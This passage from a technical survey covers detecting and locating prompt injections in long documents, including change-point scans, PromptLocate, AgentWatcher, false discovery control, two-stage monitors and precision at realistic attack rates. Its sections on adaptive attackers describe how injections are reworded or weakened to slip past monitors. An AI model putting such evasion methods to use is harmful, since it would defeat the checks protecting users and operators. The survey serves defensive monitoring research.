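| Perplexity, 1 token | 39.3% | 14.5% | 46.3% | 76% |
| Perplexity, 5 tokens | 37.4% | 23.1% | 39.5% | 63% |
| Perplexity, 10 tokens | 39.9% | 36.1% | 24.0% | 40% |
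| Perplexity, 15 tokens | 33.7% | 27.6% | 38.7% | 58% |
| Perplexity, 20 tokens | 45.1% | 37.9% | 17.0% | 31% |

Of the prompts CPD Online flagged, 79.6% had alarms only inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. The other 20.4% were all benign, so every alarm CPD Online raised on an attack fell inside the suffix.

The comparison favours CPD Online in one respect. Perplexity windows lie on a fixed grid, so a 20-token window will usually straddle the start of the suffix, and an alarm there counts as a boundary error even if the suffix caused it. CUSUM takes time to build up, so its alarms naturally come after the start. The test also doesn't measure the distance between the estimated and true starts. The results are good evidence that CPD Online responds to the suffix, but not that it can mark the suffix to within a few tokens.

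### Searching with a detector: PromptLocate

Many detectors return one result for a whole text, so there are no token scores to add up. *PromptLocate* locates injections by running such a detector on different parts of a document.

The method first divides each sentence into segments by computing the cosine similarity between the embeddings of neighbouring words. It starts a new segment wherever the similarity falls below zero, a threshold the researchers chose on validation data. In one test with injections at random positions, the segments averaged 11 words. Of the segments that contained injected text, 72% contained only injected text, compared with 55% when the researchers divided the text into sentences.

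PromptLocate then uses binary search to find the shortest run of segments from the start of the document that the detector flags, and marks the last segment in that run as injected. Each detector call halves the range of possible segments, so a document with 1,000 segments takes about 10 calls instead of 1,000. PromptLocate then removes the marked segment and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the rest.

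Testing progressively longer prefixes of the text gives the detector more context than testing segments one by one. The detector used, DataSentinel, missed 81% of contaminated segments when given them separately, and retraining it on fragments lowered this only to 63%. Searching over prefixes raised the accuracy score, described below, from 0.55 to 0.92 with the original DataSentinel, but only from 0.96 to 0.97 with the retrained version.

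The third step looks for injected data, which a detector of instructions tends to miss. An attacker might ask which of two sentences complains about poor quality and then supply the sentences. The sentences are part of the attack but contain no instruction. For text after a marked instruction, PromptLocate uses GPT-2, a small language model, to compare two probabilities:

log P(later text | earlier clean text) − log P(later text | earlier clean text + suspect segments).

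If the difference is positive, the suspect segments make the later text less likely, which suggests they don't belong there. PromptLocate marks the shortest run of segments that gives a positive difference and whose removal leaves text the detector accepts. If no run qualifies, it marks everything up to the next instruction it has found. Leaving out this step lowered the accuracy score from 0.97 to 0.89.

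Accuracy is measured with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the marked text and the actual injection, and combines precision and recall. PromptLocate scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on seven kinds of attack, with precision and recall of at least 0.95. Six methods that trace a model's answer back to parts of its input scored between 0.21 and 0.78. These attacks put the injection at the end of the text, which makes one boundary easy to find. Moving the injection to a random position lowered PromptLocate's score to 0.92.

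Results were more mixed on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, with precision from 0.86 to 0.98 and recall from 0.73 to 0.96. Recall was lowest on tasks in the messaging app Slack, but removing the marked text there still reduced attack success from 92% to 5%, so the missed words were apparently not essential to the attack.

These texts are short. PromptLocate took 10 seconds on a 76-word input and 22 seconds on a 356-word one. Liu and colleagues tested it on long documents in *LongPIBench*. They used DataSentinel to detect injections, PromptLocate to locate them, and Llama 3.1 8B to do the task on the remaining text. The table comes from their test of context length.

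| Text given to the model | Attacks that succeeded without a defense | Attacks that succeeded after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% |

As with MetaSecAlign, the last figure equals the average over all four scenarios. The separate result for paper review is 56%, so the true increase may be larger. On real papers, 87% of attacks succeeded after removal.

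DataSentinel's tendency to flag every long paper, even clean ones, could explain why PromptLocate failed. PromptLocate's binary search works only if the detector accepts every prefix without an injection and flags every prefix that contains one. If the detector flags any text that is long enough, the search finds the length at which flagging starts, and PromptLocate removes a harmless segment there. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

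### Keeping the text around a high-scoring window

The marked boundaries matter less when a second model checks the suspicious text. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to choose a few passages and has a language model check them for injected instructions.

After an agent proposes an action, AgentWatcher measures the attention weights from the action's tokens to each token in the context. It averages these weights over all heads and layers and finds the small window with the highest average. Attention often concentrates on a few tokens, such as punctuation marks, that collect information from the words around them, so the window may cover only a fragment of the instruction.

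AgentWatcher keeps a fixed number of tokens before and after the window. It repeats the search to get several passages that don't overlap. Each passage forms around a peak, which avoids the fixed segment boundaries that could cut an instruction in two. An instruction longer than the passage can still lose its ends.

The second model receives the passages, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. It outputs yes or no and quotes any instruction it finds. The quotation locates the instruction more precisely than the passage does.

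On six sets of long documents, two kinds of attack succeeded between 11% and 89% of the time without a defense and at most 6% of the time with AgentWatcher. Performance on clean documents fell by no more than one percentage point. The results are for the complete system, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the surrounding text. The method also requires the agent to produce an action first, so a monitor that checks documents in advance can't use it.

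### Counting spans instead of windows

A document can contain several injections, and a reviewer may receive flagged spans from many documents at once. The false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged spans that are benign, is therefore a natural error rate to limit.

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th is at most αi/N, and flags the first i. The cutoff rises when there are more low p-values. If most discoveries are real, a few more false ones only slightly increase the proportion that are false.

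When windows overlap, this procedure counts each injection many times. Suppose 21 flagged windows come from one injection and three come from a single cluster of false alarms. Then 12.5% of the flagged windows are false (3 of 24), but half of the flagged spans are false (1 of 2).

The repeated counts also raise the cutoff. In the running example with α = 10%, a single discovery would need a p-value of at most 0.000005. The injection produces about 35 windows that count as discoveries, so the procedure's final cutoff is about 35 times as high. At that cutoff, the benign text contains about 0.75 false clumps on average, and roughly 30% of the flagged spans would be false instead of the intended 10%.

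Siegmund, Zhang and Yakir (2011), in *False discovery rate for scanning statistics*, group neighbouring alarms and count each group as one discovery. The false discovery rate is then the expected share of groups that are false. They assume that the number of false groups approximately follows a Poisson distribution and doesn't depend on the number of true ones. If λ is the expected number of false groups and the monitor finds R groups in total, then

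λ/(R + 1)

has the same average as the false share under this assumption. For example, take 100 documents and a threshold that produces 0.01 false clumps per document, so λ = 1. If the monitor flags nine groups, the estimated false share is 1/10.

Another solution is to test only peaks. Schwartzman, Gavrilov and Adler (2011), in *Multiple testing of local maxima for detection of peaks in 1D*, smooth the sequence and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to p-values computed at the local maxima. A moving average turns a flat injected span into a single peak, so the span should be counted about once. They prove that their method controls the false discovery rate in very long sequences if the noise is Gaussian and has the same statistical properties throughout.

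Both methods treat a false span of 300 tokens like one of 20. Wang, Ma and Ma (2026), in *Query-Efficient Scan-and-Search Watermark Localization*, instead control the expected share of flagged tokens that lie in benign blocks. They divide a document of N tokens into blocks and compute an e-value for each, which is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the block is benign. A likelihood ratio is one example. They sort the blocks by e-value and find the largest i for which the i-th e-value is at least

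N/(αC_i),

where C_i is the number of tokens in the top i blocks. They then flag those i blocks.

To prove the bound, let C be the total number of flagged tokens. Every flagged block j has an e-value E_j of at least N/(αC), so its share of the flagged tokens, L_j/C, is at most αL_jE_j/N. For a benign block, the expected value of E_j is at most 1, so the block's expected share is at most αL_j/N. Summing over all benign blocks gives a total expected share of at most α. This holds however the blocks depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

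In the running example with α = 10%, a single 40-token block needs an e-value of 5,000. If a block coincides with the injected span, its likelihood ratio exceeds 5,000 about 97% of the time. The guarantee requires valid e-values, but multiplying token likelihood ratios that ignore correlation usually doesn't produce them.

### What watermark detectors gain from a known benign distribution

The last method locates watermarked passages in documents that mix human and machine writing, which closely resembles locating injections. The important difference is that, as with ByteMark, a secret key normally gives unwatermarked tokens independent scores with an exactly known distribution, so the detector doesn't have to estimate it.

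*Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar, 2025) uses this in a method called WISER. For a document of n tokens, WISER typically starts with blocks of about √n tokens and keeps those whose sums exceed a threshold. Because the null distribution is known, WISER can set this threshold from the highest block sum expected in unwatermarked text. It then joins neighbouring blocks, discards short runs, extends the rest slightly and searches each region for the best start and end.

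The final search subtracts an allowance from each score, then picks the span that minimizes the sum of the scores outside it. This is the same as maximizing the sum inside, so it finds CUSUM's highest-scoring segment. The allowance has to be less than half the smallest rise in the mean, but the rise can vary from token to token, as it probably does in injected text. For a single watermarked passage, Bonnerjee and colleagues prove that the typical number of wrongly marked tokens doesn't grow with document length.

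WISER's first stage would not suit short injections. In a 20,000-token context, its blocks are about 141 tokens long, so a 40-token injection with δ = 1 has a signal of only 3.4 within a block. WISER would also tend to discard an isolated block, and its guarantee for several passages assumes that they are much longer than a block.

*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents SPOT, a method that tests each token separately because editing can scatter watermarked words through a text. SPOT compares the number of tokens above each of a series of thresholds with the number expected by chance, then flags as many tokens as it can while keeping the estimated share of false flags low. After random edits, the tokens it flagged overlapped more with the true watermarked tokens than WISER's did.

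Blanchet and colleagues also prove that finding some watermarked tokens with few errors is harder than detecting that a watermark is present. In the settings they study, no method that judges each token separately can find nearly all the watermarked tokens without many false discoveries. An injection monitor can avoid this limit if the injected tokens are adjacent and it sums their scores.

The monitor can't reuse the scores that led it to a span as if they were new evidence, and a known distribution also helps with this subtler problem. Wei, Bao and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *FissionGuard*. If a detector stops at the first token with a p-value below 0.01, that token's p-value is certain to be below 0.01, even in unwatermarked text.

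FissionGuard splits each token's evidence in two. If z is the token's standardized score and v is random noise from a standard normal distribution, an equal split gives

(z − v)/√2 and (z + v)/√2.

If z is also standard normal, the two values are independent. FissionGuard uses the first to find a passage and the second to test whether more than a set share of its tokens carry the watermark. Wei and colleagues prove that this controls the false discovery rate among the reported passages. But splitting the evidence weakens the signal in both parts. In the running example, each part's signal would be 4.5 instead of 6.3, and the best-placed window would pass the threshold of 4.65 only about 43% of the time.

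*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the share of watermarked tokens in any passages a reader chooses. The bounds hold for all possible choices at once, so someone reviewing a suspicious document could look at the scores before deciding which passages to check.

An injection monitor loses these guarantees because it has to learn what benign scores look like from other documents. FissionGuard needs the two halves of its evidence to be independent, but neighbouring scores are correlated, so a high value in one half makes high values at nearby tokens in the other half more likely. The bounds in He et al. require each benign score to be equally likely to fall above or below the median, regardless of its size and the other scores. Token-weighted e-values allow blocks to depend on each other, but an unusual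 type of benign document could push the average e-value above 1.

The monitor can still use the likelihood ratio to estimate the ends of a span while keeping the document-level guarantee from calibration. Each document's highest score gives one p-value, and the monitor can apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to documents instead of windows. This takes a lot of calibration data when attacks are rare. Flagging a single injected document among 1,000 at a 10% false discovery rate requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, which takes at least 9,999 benign calibration documents. If ten of the 1,000 contain strong injections, 999 benign documents can be enough.

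## Benign instructions, uneven text and deliberate evasion

Calibration limits false alarms on documents that resemble the calibration set, but it doesn't make benign text look less like an attack or control how many attacks the monitor misses. Three problems remain: ordinary documents contain instructions, scores shift from one part of a document to another, and attackers can change their wording in response to the monitor.

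### Benign text that contains instructions

Manuals, recipes and code comments contain instructions, and security articles quote real attacks. A scorer that responds to instructions will give these passages high scores. If the calibration set contains many of them, the threshold rises and the monitor misses attacks, but if it contains few, they cause false alarms later.

Some scorers react to single words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting one word common in attacks raised refusals of benign inputs by 40–50%, while matched control words had no such effect. StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, refused about 70% of benign samples containing words such as "ignore" and "override" in a small test in *The Autonomy Tax* (2026). One of these samples explained how to ignore whitespace when comparing two versions of a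 file.

Better training can reduce false alarms caused by trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), false alarms from a safety classifier called Granite rose from 1.8% on benign prompts with one trigger word to 10.6% on prompts with three, while another classifier, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. But according to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), tests built around trigger words may understate the problem in realistic text. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a complete set of defenses flagged 5.7% of benign passages. Most of the flagged passages contained instruction-like language, such as descriptions of system commands in technical documentation.

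The user's request can help separate a useful instruction from an attack. "Delete all previous output" belongs in a disk-utility manual but not in a news story. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a small language model to judge whether a retrieved passage was safe, given the passage and the user's question. A larger model generated the training and test examples, and a second model checked the labels.

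The test also included 120 pairs of passages. Both passages in a pair contained the same sentence, which was legitimate documentation in one and an attack in the other.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Benign passages flagged | Pairs with both passages labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, passage only | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier, passage only | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54% |
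| Rai's model, question and passage | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75% |

The pairs show a basic limit of scanning with a scorer that uses only the text inside each window. A window that covers just the shared sentence gets the same score in both passages, so any threshold flags both or neither. The classifiers in the table did better because they had access to the rest of the passage.

Most of the improvement over Prompt Guard remained when Rai removed the user's question. The model still caught 98.7% of attacks, and it flagged 3.8% of benign passages instead of 2.6%, a difference of about four passages out of 342. Pairing passages with unrelated questions raised the false alarm rate to 8.5%, so the model does use the question, but mainly in ambiguous cases. Training on similar text probably explains much of the improvement that didn't depend on the question, since the same generator produced the training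 and test examples.

In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compare instructions with the user's task. Their classifier sorts inputs into three groups: those with instructions that conflict with the task, those with instructions that support it, and those with no instructions. If a user asks for help with editing, a grammar tool's advice to "use active voice for clarity" counts as an instruction that supports the task. The classifier uses the attention between each token of the input and each token of the user's request. Its error rates on tool outputs in their benchmark were a few percent or less.

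AlignSentinel averages over all pairs of tokens, so it would probably dilute the signal from a short injection in a long document. A monitor could instead scan the document first and pass only the flagged passages to a classifier that knows the user's request. If this second stage cleared three quarters of the scan's false alarms, the scan could run at a 4% false alarm rate while the combined rate stayed at 1%. In the running example, the scan's threshold would fall from 4.65 to 4.33 and its power would rise from 95% to 98%, before counting attacks that the second stage wrongly cleared.

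The second stage should be calibrated on flagged passages, because they are harder to classify than average. Rai's model made one error in each of 30 pairs. If all 30 errors were false alarms, the model flagged 25% of the benign passages in the pairs, about ten times its overall false-alarm rate.

A broad user request, such as "Summarize this file", is also less useful because it doesn't indicate which instructions belong in the file. A security article that quotes an attack is even harder to handle, because the quotation conflicts with the request just as a real attack would. A reviewer can usually tell the quotation from a real attack, but software that deletes every flagged span would remove the article's main example.

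### Scores that drift within a document

A table, a block of code, a paragraph in another language or a pasted email can raise scores slightly for thousands of tokens. Suppose 2,000 benign tokens in the running example have a mean score of 0.3 instead of 0, which is less than a third of the rise inside the injected span.

The average 40-token window in that stretch now scores 0.3 × √40 ≈ 1.9, so a random increase of only 2.75 brings it to the threshold of 4.65. The clump formula gives an average of 0.87 clumps of false alarms in the stretch, compared with 0.001 in the same amount of ordinary text. About 58% of such documents have at least one false alarm there.

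CUSUM has the same problem. With an allowance of 0.5, the running total falls by 0.2 per token instead of 0.5, and Siegmund's formula gives an average of about 3,100 tokens before a false alarm instead of two million. With an allowance of 0.25, the total rises by 0.05 per token and usually crosses its threshold within a few hundred tokens.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary document | False alarms, document with the shifted stretch |
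|---|---|---|
| 40-token scan | 1% | about 58% |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5 | 1% | about 48% |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.25 | 1% | nearly 100% |

A more sensitive statistic would make this worse. The whole stretch has a signal of 0.3 × √2,000 ≈ 13.4, more than twice the injection's 6.3, so a method that is good at finding long, weak injections will flag the stretch almost every time. The monitor needs to use the shift's duration, which is much longer than an injection's.

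One way is to compare each window with the text around it. The monitor subtracts the average score of m neighbouring tokens, half on each side, from the window's average. The baseline has noise of its own, so the signal becomes

δ√w / √(1 + w/m).

With m = 400, the signal in the running example falls from 6.3 to 6.0 and power falls from 95% to about 91%. In exchange, the shifted stretch raises the false alarm rate from 1% to only about 1.2%, because the baseline is wrong only near the ends of the stretch. With m = 80, the baseline is much noisier and power falls to about two thirds.

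More power is lost if the injection lies inside the shifted stretch. If its scores still average 1, they are only 0.7 above their surroundings, so the signal falls to 4.2 and power to about 33%. An injection much longer than the window also raises its own baseline. The baseline should therefore be several times as long as the longest injection the monitor is meant to find, but shorter than the stretches it has to correct for. Using the median of the neighbouring scores limits the influence of a few high ones, but reduces power slightly further.

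Another option is to calibrate each type of document separately. Suppose one document in ten contains the shifted stretch. A single threshold of about 5.4 would keep the overall false alarm rate at 1%, but nearly all the false alarms would come from that tenth of the documents, and power would be about 83% for both types. With separate thresholds, ordinary documents could keep a threshold of 4.65 and 95% power. The uneven documents would need a threshold of about 6.0, which would lower their power to about 62%. Each type would also need its own calibration documents in every length bin.

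A detector's false positive rate can vary widely between types of text. On tool outputs in Jia and colleagues' benchmark, DataSentinel flagged 48% of benign inputs about entertainment and 46% of those about language, but at most 6% in each of the other six domains.

The share of attacks a detector catches also varies. Szczepaniak and colleagues set three existing detectors to flag at most about 1% of benign texts, first on short documents and then on agent traffic, much of it in JSON.

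| Detector | Attacks caught in short documents | Attacks caught in agent traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 17.6% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 1.2% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 56.6% |

The detector that performed worst on short documents performed best on agent traffic. Setting a separate threshold for each document type can equalize false-alarm rates, but it can't make a scorer better at detecting injections in the types of text it handles badly.

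### Attackers who adapt

δ and L, treated as fixed so far, depend in practice on what the attacker writes, as does whether the injected tokens are contiguous. Contiguity matters because a scan gets its full signal of δ√L only if one window can contain all the injected tokens. If δ in the running example fell from 1 to 0.5, the best-placed window would exceed the threshold 7% of the time instead of 95%.

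Detection depends on the distance between the distributions of benign and injected scores. If the two are identical, a contaminated document raises an alarm as often as a benign one, whatever the threshold. If their means differ by 0.1 standard deviations, even a monitor given the location of the 40 injected tokens would catch 4.5% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

A guarantee on false alarms doesn't help against deliberate evasion, because its proof involves only benign documents. A monitor that ignored the text and flagged 1% of documents at random would meet a 1% limit on false alarms but catch only 1% of attacks. Measured detection rates hold only for the attacks used to measure them. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of going undetected, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed in evading the monitor.

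Tests with fixed attacks have often overstated how well defenses work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. On one model in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged across defenses, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. More attempts also help the attacker. The most robust model in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest query budget.

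*PromptLocate* tests its own method against eight adaptive attacks. Four target the way the method divides text into segments, two target its detector, and two target its search for injected data. The method still located the injections well, with ROUGE-L scores from 0.86 to 0.96, and removing the marked text lowered attack success to between 3% and 9%. Some of these attacks were already weak before removal. They succeeded between 14% and 45% of the time, compared with 50% for the standard attack they were based on.

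The researchers also assumed in these tests that a detector had already flagged the document. They point out that an attack that evades the detector evades PromptLocate too, because the search never starts. The results therefore show that PromptLocate can locate disguised injections, but not that a complete monitor would catch them.

Geng and colleagues make a stronger argument for PISanitizer, which removes text that attracts a model's attention when the model is told to follow any instruction. They argue that the more effectively an instruction makes a model obey, the more attention it attracts and the easier it is to remove. In the terms used here, an attacker can't lower δ without weakening the attack. Their first tests supported this. Six adaptive attacks succeeded between 35% and 82% of the time without a defense, and at most 4% of the time with PISanitizer.

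*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, reached a different result. It used a language model to rewrite each injection repeatedly, based on the defended system's responses. The table gives averages over 13 datasets, six of them made up of long documents. The standard attack adds phrases that tell the model to disregard its task, while the plain attack contains only the attacker's instruction.

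| Defense | Task performance without an attack | Standard attack succeeds | Plain instruction succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 27% | 79% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 25% | 30% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The adaptive attack succeeded against PISanitizer 80% of the time on the six sets of long documents. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack, but only by blocking most benign inputs as well.

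The dilemma may still exist, but it isn't strong enough to protect PISanitizer. One possible reason is that the injection has to influence the model doing the user's task, while PISanitizer measures attention in another model with a different prompt, so text can affect the first model without standing out in the second. *PIArena* doesn't test this explanation.

When Jia and colleagues attacked AlignSentinel with an algorithm that searched for better wording, the detector missed slightly more attacks, but the attacks became much less effective. The search ran for only 50 steps per example, so this is weak evidence about a determined attacker.

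Szczepaniak and colleagues state that they didn't test DeFuse against an adaptive attacker, who would rephrase the condition to avoid detection. They did test it on attacks built from phrases missing from its training data. It caught 88.0% of these, compared with nearly all attacks built from familiar phrases, while flagging 4.7% of benign documents. These attacks had the same goals as those in training, and nobody chose the new phrases to evade the detector, so recall against a real adversary could be much lower.

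Some attacks contain no instruction. An attacker can instead plant a false answer to a user's factual question in a document, and the model may repeat it. In *PIArena*, this succeeded 81% of the time without a defense and 67% with PISanitizer. Rai's model flagged only two of 300 such passages. These attacks fall outside the definition of prompt injection used here. They give a monitor no instructions to score, so detecting them requires checking the facts.

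Munirathinam argues that the defenses that hold up best use properties an attacker can't easily change, such as where a document came from. A monitor can therefore allow more false alarms on documents from less trusted sources. If a fifth of documents come from sources that outsiders can edit, a monitor that scans only those can allow a 5% false alarm rate on them and still flag 1% of all benign documents. In the running example, this lowers the threshold from 4.65 to 4.28 and raises power against a weaker injection (δ = 0.75) from 54% to 68%. The gain disappears if an attacker can place text in a trusted source, so the list of trusted sources has to be short.

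## Testing the monitor and running it on real traffic

Somebody has to deal with every alarm, so the number of alarms per day matters as much as the error rates. Suppose the monitor in the running example checks a million documents a day, and one in 10,000 contains an injected instruction. With the Bonferroni threshold of 4.89, it catches 92% of attacks and wrongly flags at most 1% of benign documents. At the full 1%, a day's alarms are:

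- 100 contaminated documents × 92% = 92 true alarms
- 999,900 benign documents × 1% = 9,999 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A reviewer would need 168 hours to check one day's alarms at one minute each.

The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)α),

where π is the share of documents that are contaminated, r is the recall and α is the document-level false alarm rate. When attacks are rare, half the alarms are real only if α is about as small as πr. Here that is 0.0092%, so the monitor has to cut its false alarms about a hundredfold.

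At α = 0.01%, the Bonferroni correction limits each of the 19,961 windows to a false alarm rate of about five in a billion, which raises the threshold to 5.73. A window on the injected span exceeds that threshold with probability Φ(6.32 − 5.73), or about 72%.

| False alarm rate | Threshold | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.89 | 92 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
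| 0.1% | 5.33 | 84 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 5.73 | 72 | 100 | 42% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the reviewer needs less than three hours a day, but the monitor misses 28 attacks instead of 8. The clump formula, which allows for overlapping windows, gives a threshold of 5.57 and a recall of 78%. Setting a threshold this strict from real documents takes at least 9,999 benign documents in each length bin.

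### How rare attacks are

The right budget depends on where the documents come from. In Nordqvist's account, one in a hundred resumes carried hidden instructions, but they are much rarer on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and confirmed real injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. That is a lower bound, because the search could find only injections that used one of the phrases. At eight per million, the monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about seven true alarms and 10,000 false ones a day.

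The phrase search did much better by this measure. It matched 20,350 pages, and nearly half of them were real injections, because it wrongly matched only about nine pages per million. Nobody knows how many injections it missed.

Benchmarks usually contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does, which makes detectors look better than they are. In *PIDS-Bench*, one detector's precision was 89% when one in 10 inputs was an injection, but 7% when one in 1,000 was. By the formula above, it would be below 1% at one in 10,000. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879 that raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. It flagged ordinary benign cases less often than benign cases chosen to resemble attacks, so its precision would also depend on the mix of the two.

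### Adding a second stage

The usual answer is the two-stage design from the previous section: a cheap scan, then a judge, typically a large language model, that reads only the flagged passages. The scan can flag more documents than people could review, because an alarm goes out only if both agree. Let r₁ and f₁ be the scan's recall and false alarm rate, and let r₂ and f₂ be the judge's rates on documents that the scan has flagged. Then

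combined recall = r₁r₂ and combined false alarm rate = f₁f₂.

If a judge checks the documents flagged by a scan with 92% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and it catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the benign documents among them, the combined system has 87% recall and a 0.01% false alarm rate. It would raise 87 true alarms and 100 false ones a day. At the same false alarm rate, the scan alone would catch only 72 attacks a day.

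If each flagged passage is 200 tokens long, the judge also processes about two million tokens a day instead of 20 billion.

The judge can't recover an attack that the scan missed, so combined recall never exceeds r₁. A stronger model doesn't necessarily catch everything that a weaker one does. In *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), a language model judge was the most accurate detector, at about 93%, but it missed some attacks that a much cheaper detector caught.

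The formulas always hold if r₂ and f₂ are measured on documents the scan has flagged. The judge's error rates on ordinary documents are valid substitutes only if the two stages make their errors independently. A manual full of commands may cause false alarms in both. Suppose one in ten of the benign documents flagged by the scan is certain to cause a false alarm in the judge, which has its usual 1% error rate on the others. The judge's false alarm rate on flagged documents is then 10.9%, and the system raises about 1,090 false alarms a day instead of 100.

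*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing, warns that two prompts to the same model, or to models from one family, tend to fail on the same inputs. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, the second stage adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of such overlap in their jailbreak classifiers. Scores from two separate classifiers were more correlated with each other than scores from a classifier and a probe on the protected model's activations. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

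### What measured systems achieve

Published two-stage systems target different threats, so their results are not directly comparable. Only one of the five below was built for instructions planted in long documents. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested it on legal contracts in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) presents the system for agent skills, which are packages of instructions that third parties write for AI agents.

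| System | Threat in the tests | What reaches the second stage | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Jailbreaks about weapons of mass destruction | About 5.5% of traffic | About 40 times less compute than one large classifier |
| Gemini probe, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | Requests for help with cyberattacks | About 8% of inputs | About 50 times cheaper than Flash alone |
| CPD Online, then LLaMA Guard | Optimized jailbreak suffixes | 78–83% of prompts | 17–22% fewer guard calls |
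| Locate-and-Judge | Malicious agent skills | Five passages from every skill | 2.8 times fewer tokens for the judge |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then Claude Opus 4.8 | Instructions in legal contracts | Contracts that Haiku flags | 6.5 times cheaper than Opus alone |

Constitutional Classifiers++ has the best evidence from real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, including any real attacks, so the false alarm rate was at most 0.05%. The second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe had escalated. The final score is a weighted sum of both stages' scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, so the second stage doesn't simply overrule it. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability.

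An earlier version used a small language model instead of a probe as its first stage. Although only about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, the first stage used 77% of the compute because it ran on all traffic. A scan that reuses existing activations or token scores avoids most of that first-stage compute.

**The Gemini system** uses two thresholds. The probe clears inputs that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to the language model. If the probe flags a share a of attacks and passes on a share m, and the language model catches a share r₂ of those passed on, the combined recall is a + mr₂. The same formula applied to benign inputs gives the false alarm rate. The language model never checks the inputs that the probe flags, so the upper threshold has to be very strict when attacks are rare.

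Kramár and colleagues report a lower error for the combination than for Flash alone, but the error bars are wide and most overlap. They also plot the trade-off between cost and error by varying the thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the combination look somewhat better than it is.

**CPD Online** saved the least. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used it to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to recognize unsafe prompts. They tested it on 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of which were attacks. At the threshold with the best F1, CPD Online saved 22.3% of calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 16.7% of calls to the second. A stricter threshold saved 42.2% and 33.8%, with the same F1 to two decimal places. But with the first version, recall was 82%, down from 85% when LLaMA Guard checked every prompt, so about 20 more attacks were missed.

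The precision and recall at that stricter setting imply that the system still flagged about 0.8% of benign prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

Locate-and-Judge gives a small language model the whole skill and ranks the skill's passages by the attention they attract. A larger model then judges the top five. In the laboratory test on 21 malicious skills, the injected passage ranked in the top five 86% of the time and in the top ten 95% of the time. It ranked first only 19% of the time, which makes sense because a skill consists largely of instructions.

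Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 public skills for about $34. Two reviewers examined 359 skills flagged either by Locate-and-Judge or by the same judge reading whole skills. They confirmed 131 as malicious and 27 as false alarms, classed 80 as offensive security tools, and could not agree on 121. The reported precision of 83% excludes the security tools and the disputed cases. If all the disputed cases were false alarms, precision would fall to 47%.

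Locate-and-Judge found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, while the judge reading whole skills found 81. The gap was largest for the 82 skills that hid an attack behind a legitimate purpose, of which Locate-and-Judge found 68 and the whole-skill judge found 37. Etteib and colleagues attribute the gap to dilution, so even a capable language model may do better with a few passages than with the full text. These counts don't give true recall, because nobody reviewed the skills that both methods passed. Most of the hidden attacks stole credentials or installed malware, and the reviewers classed only two as prompt injection.

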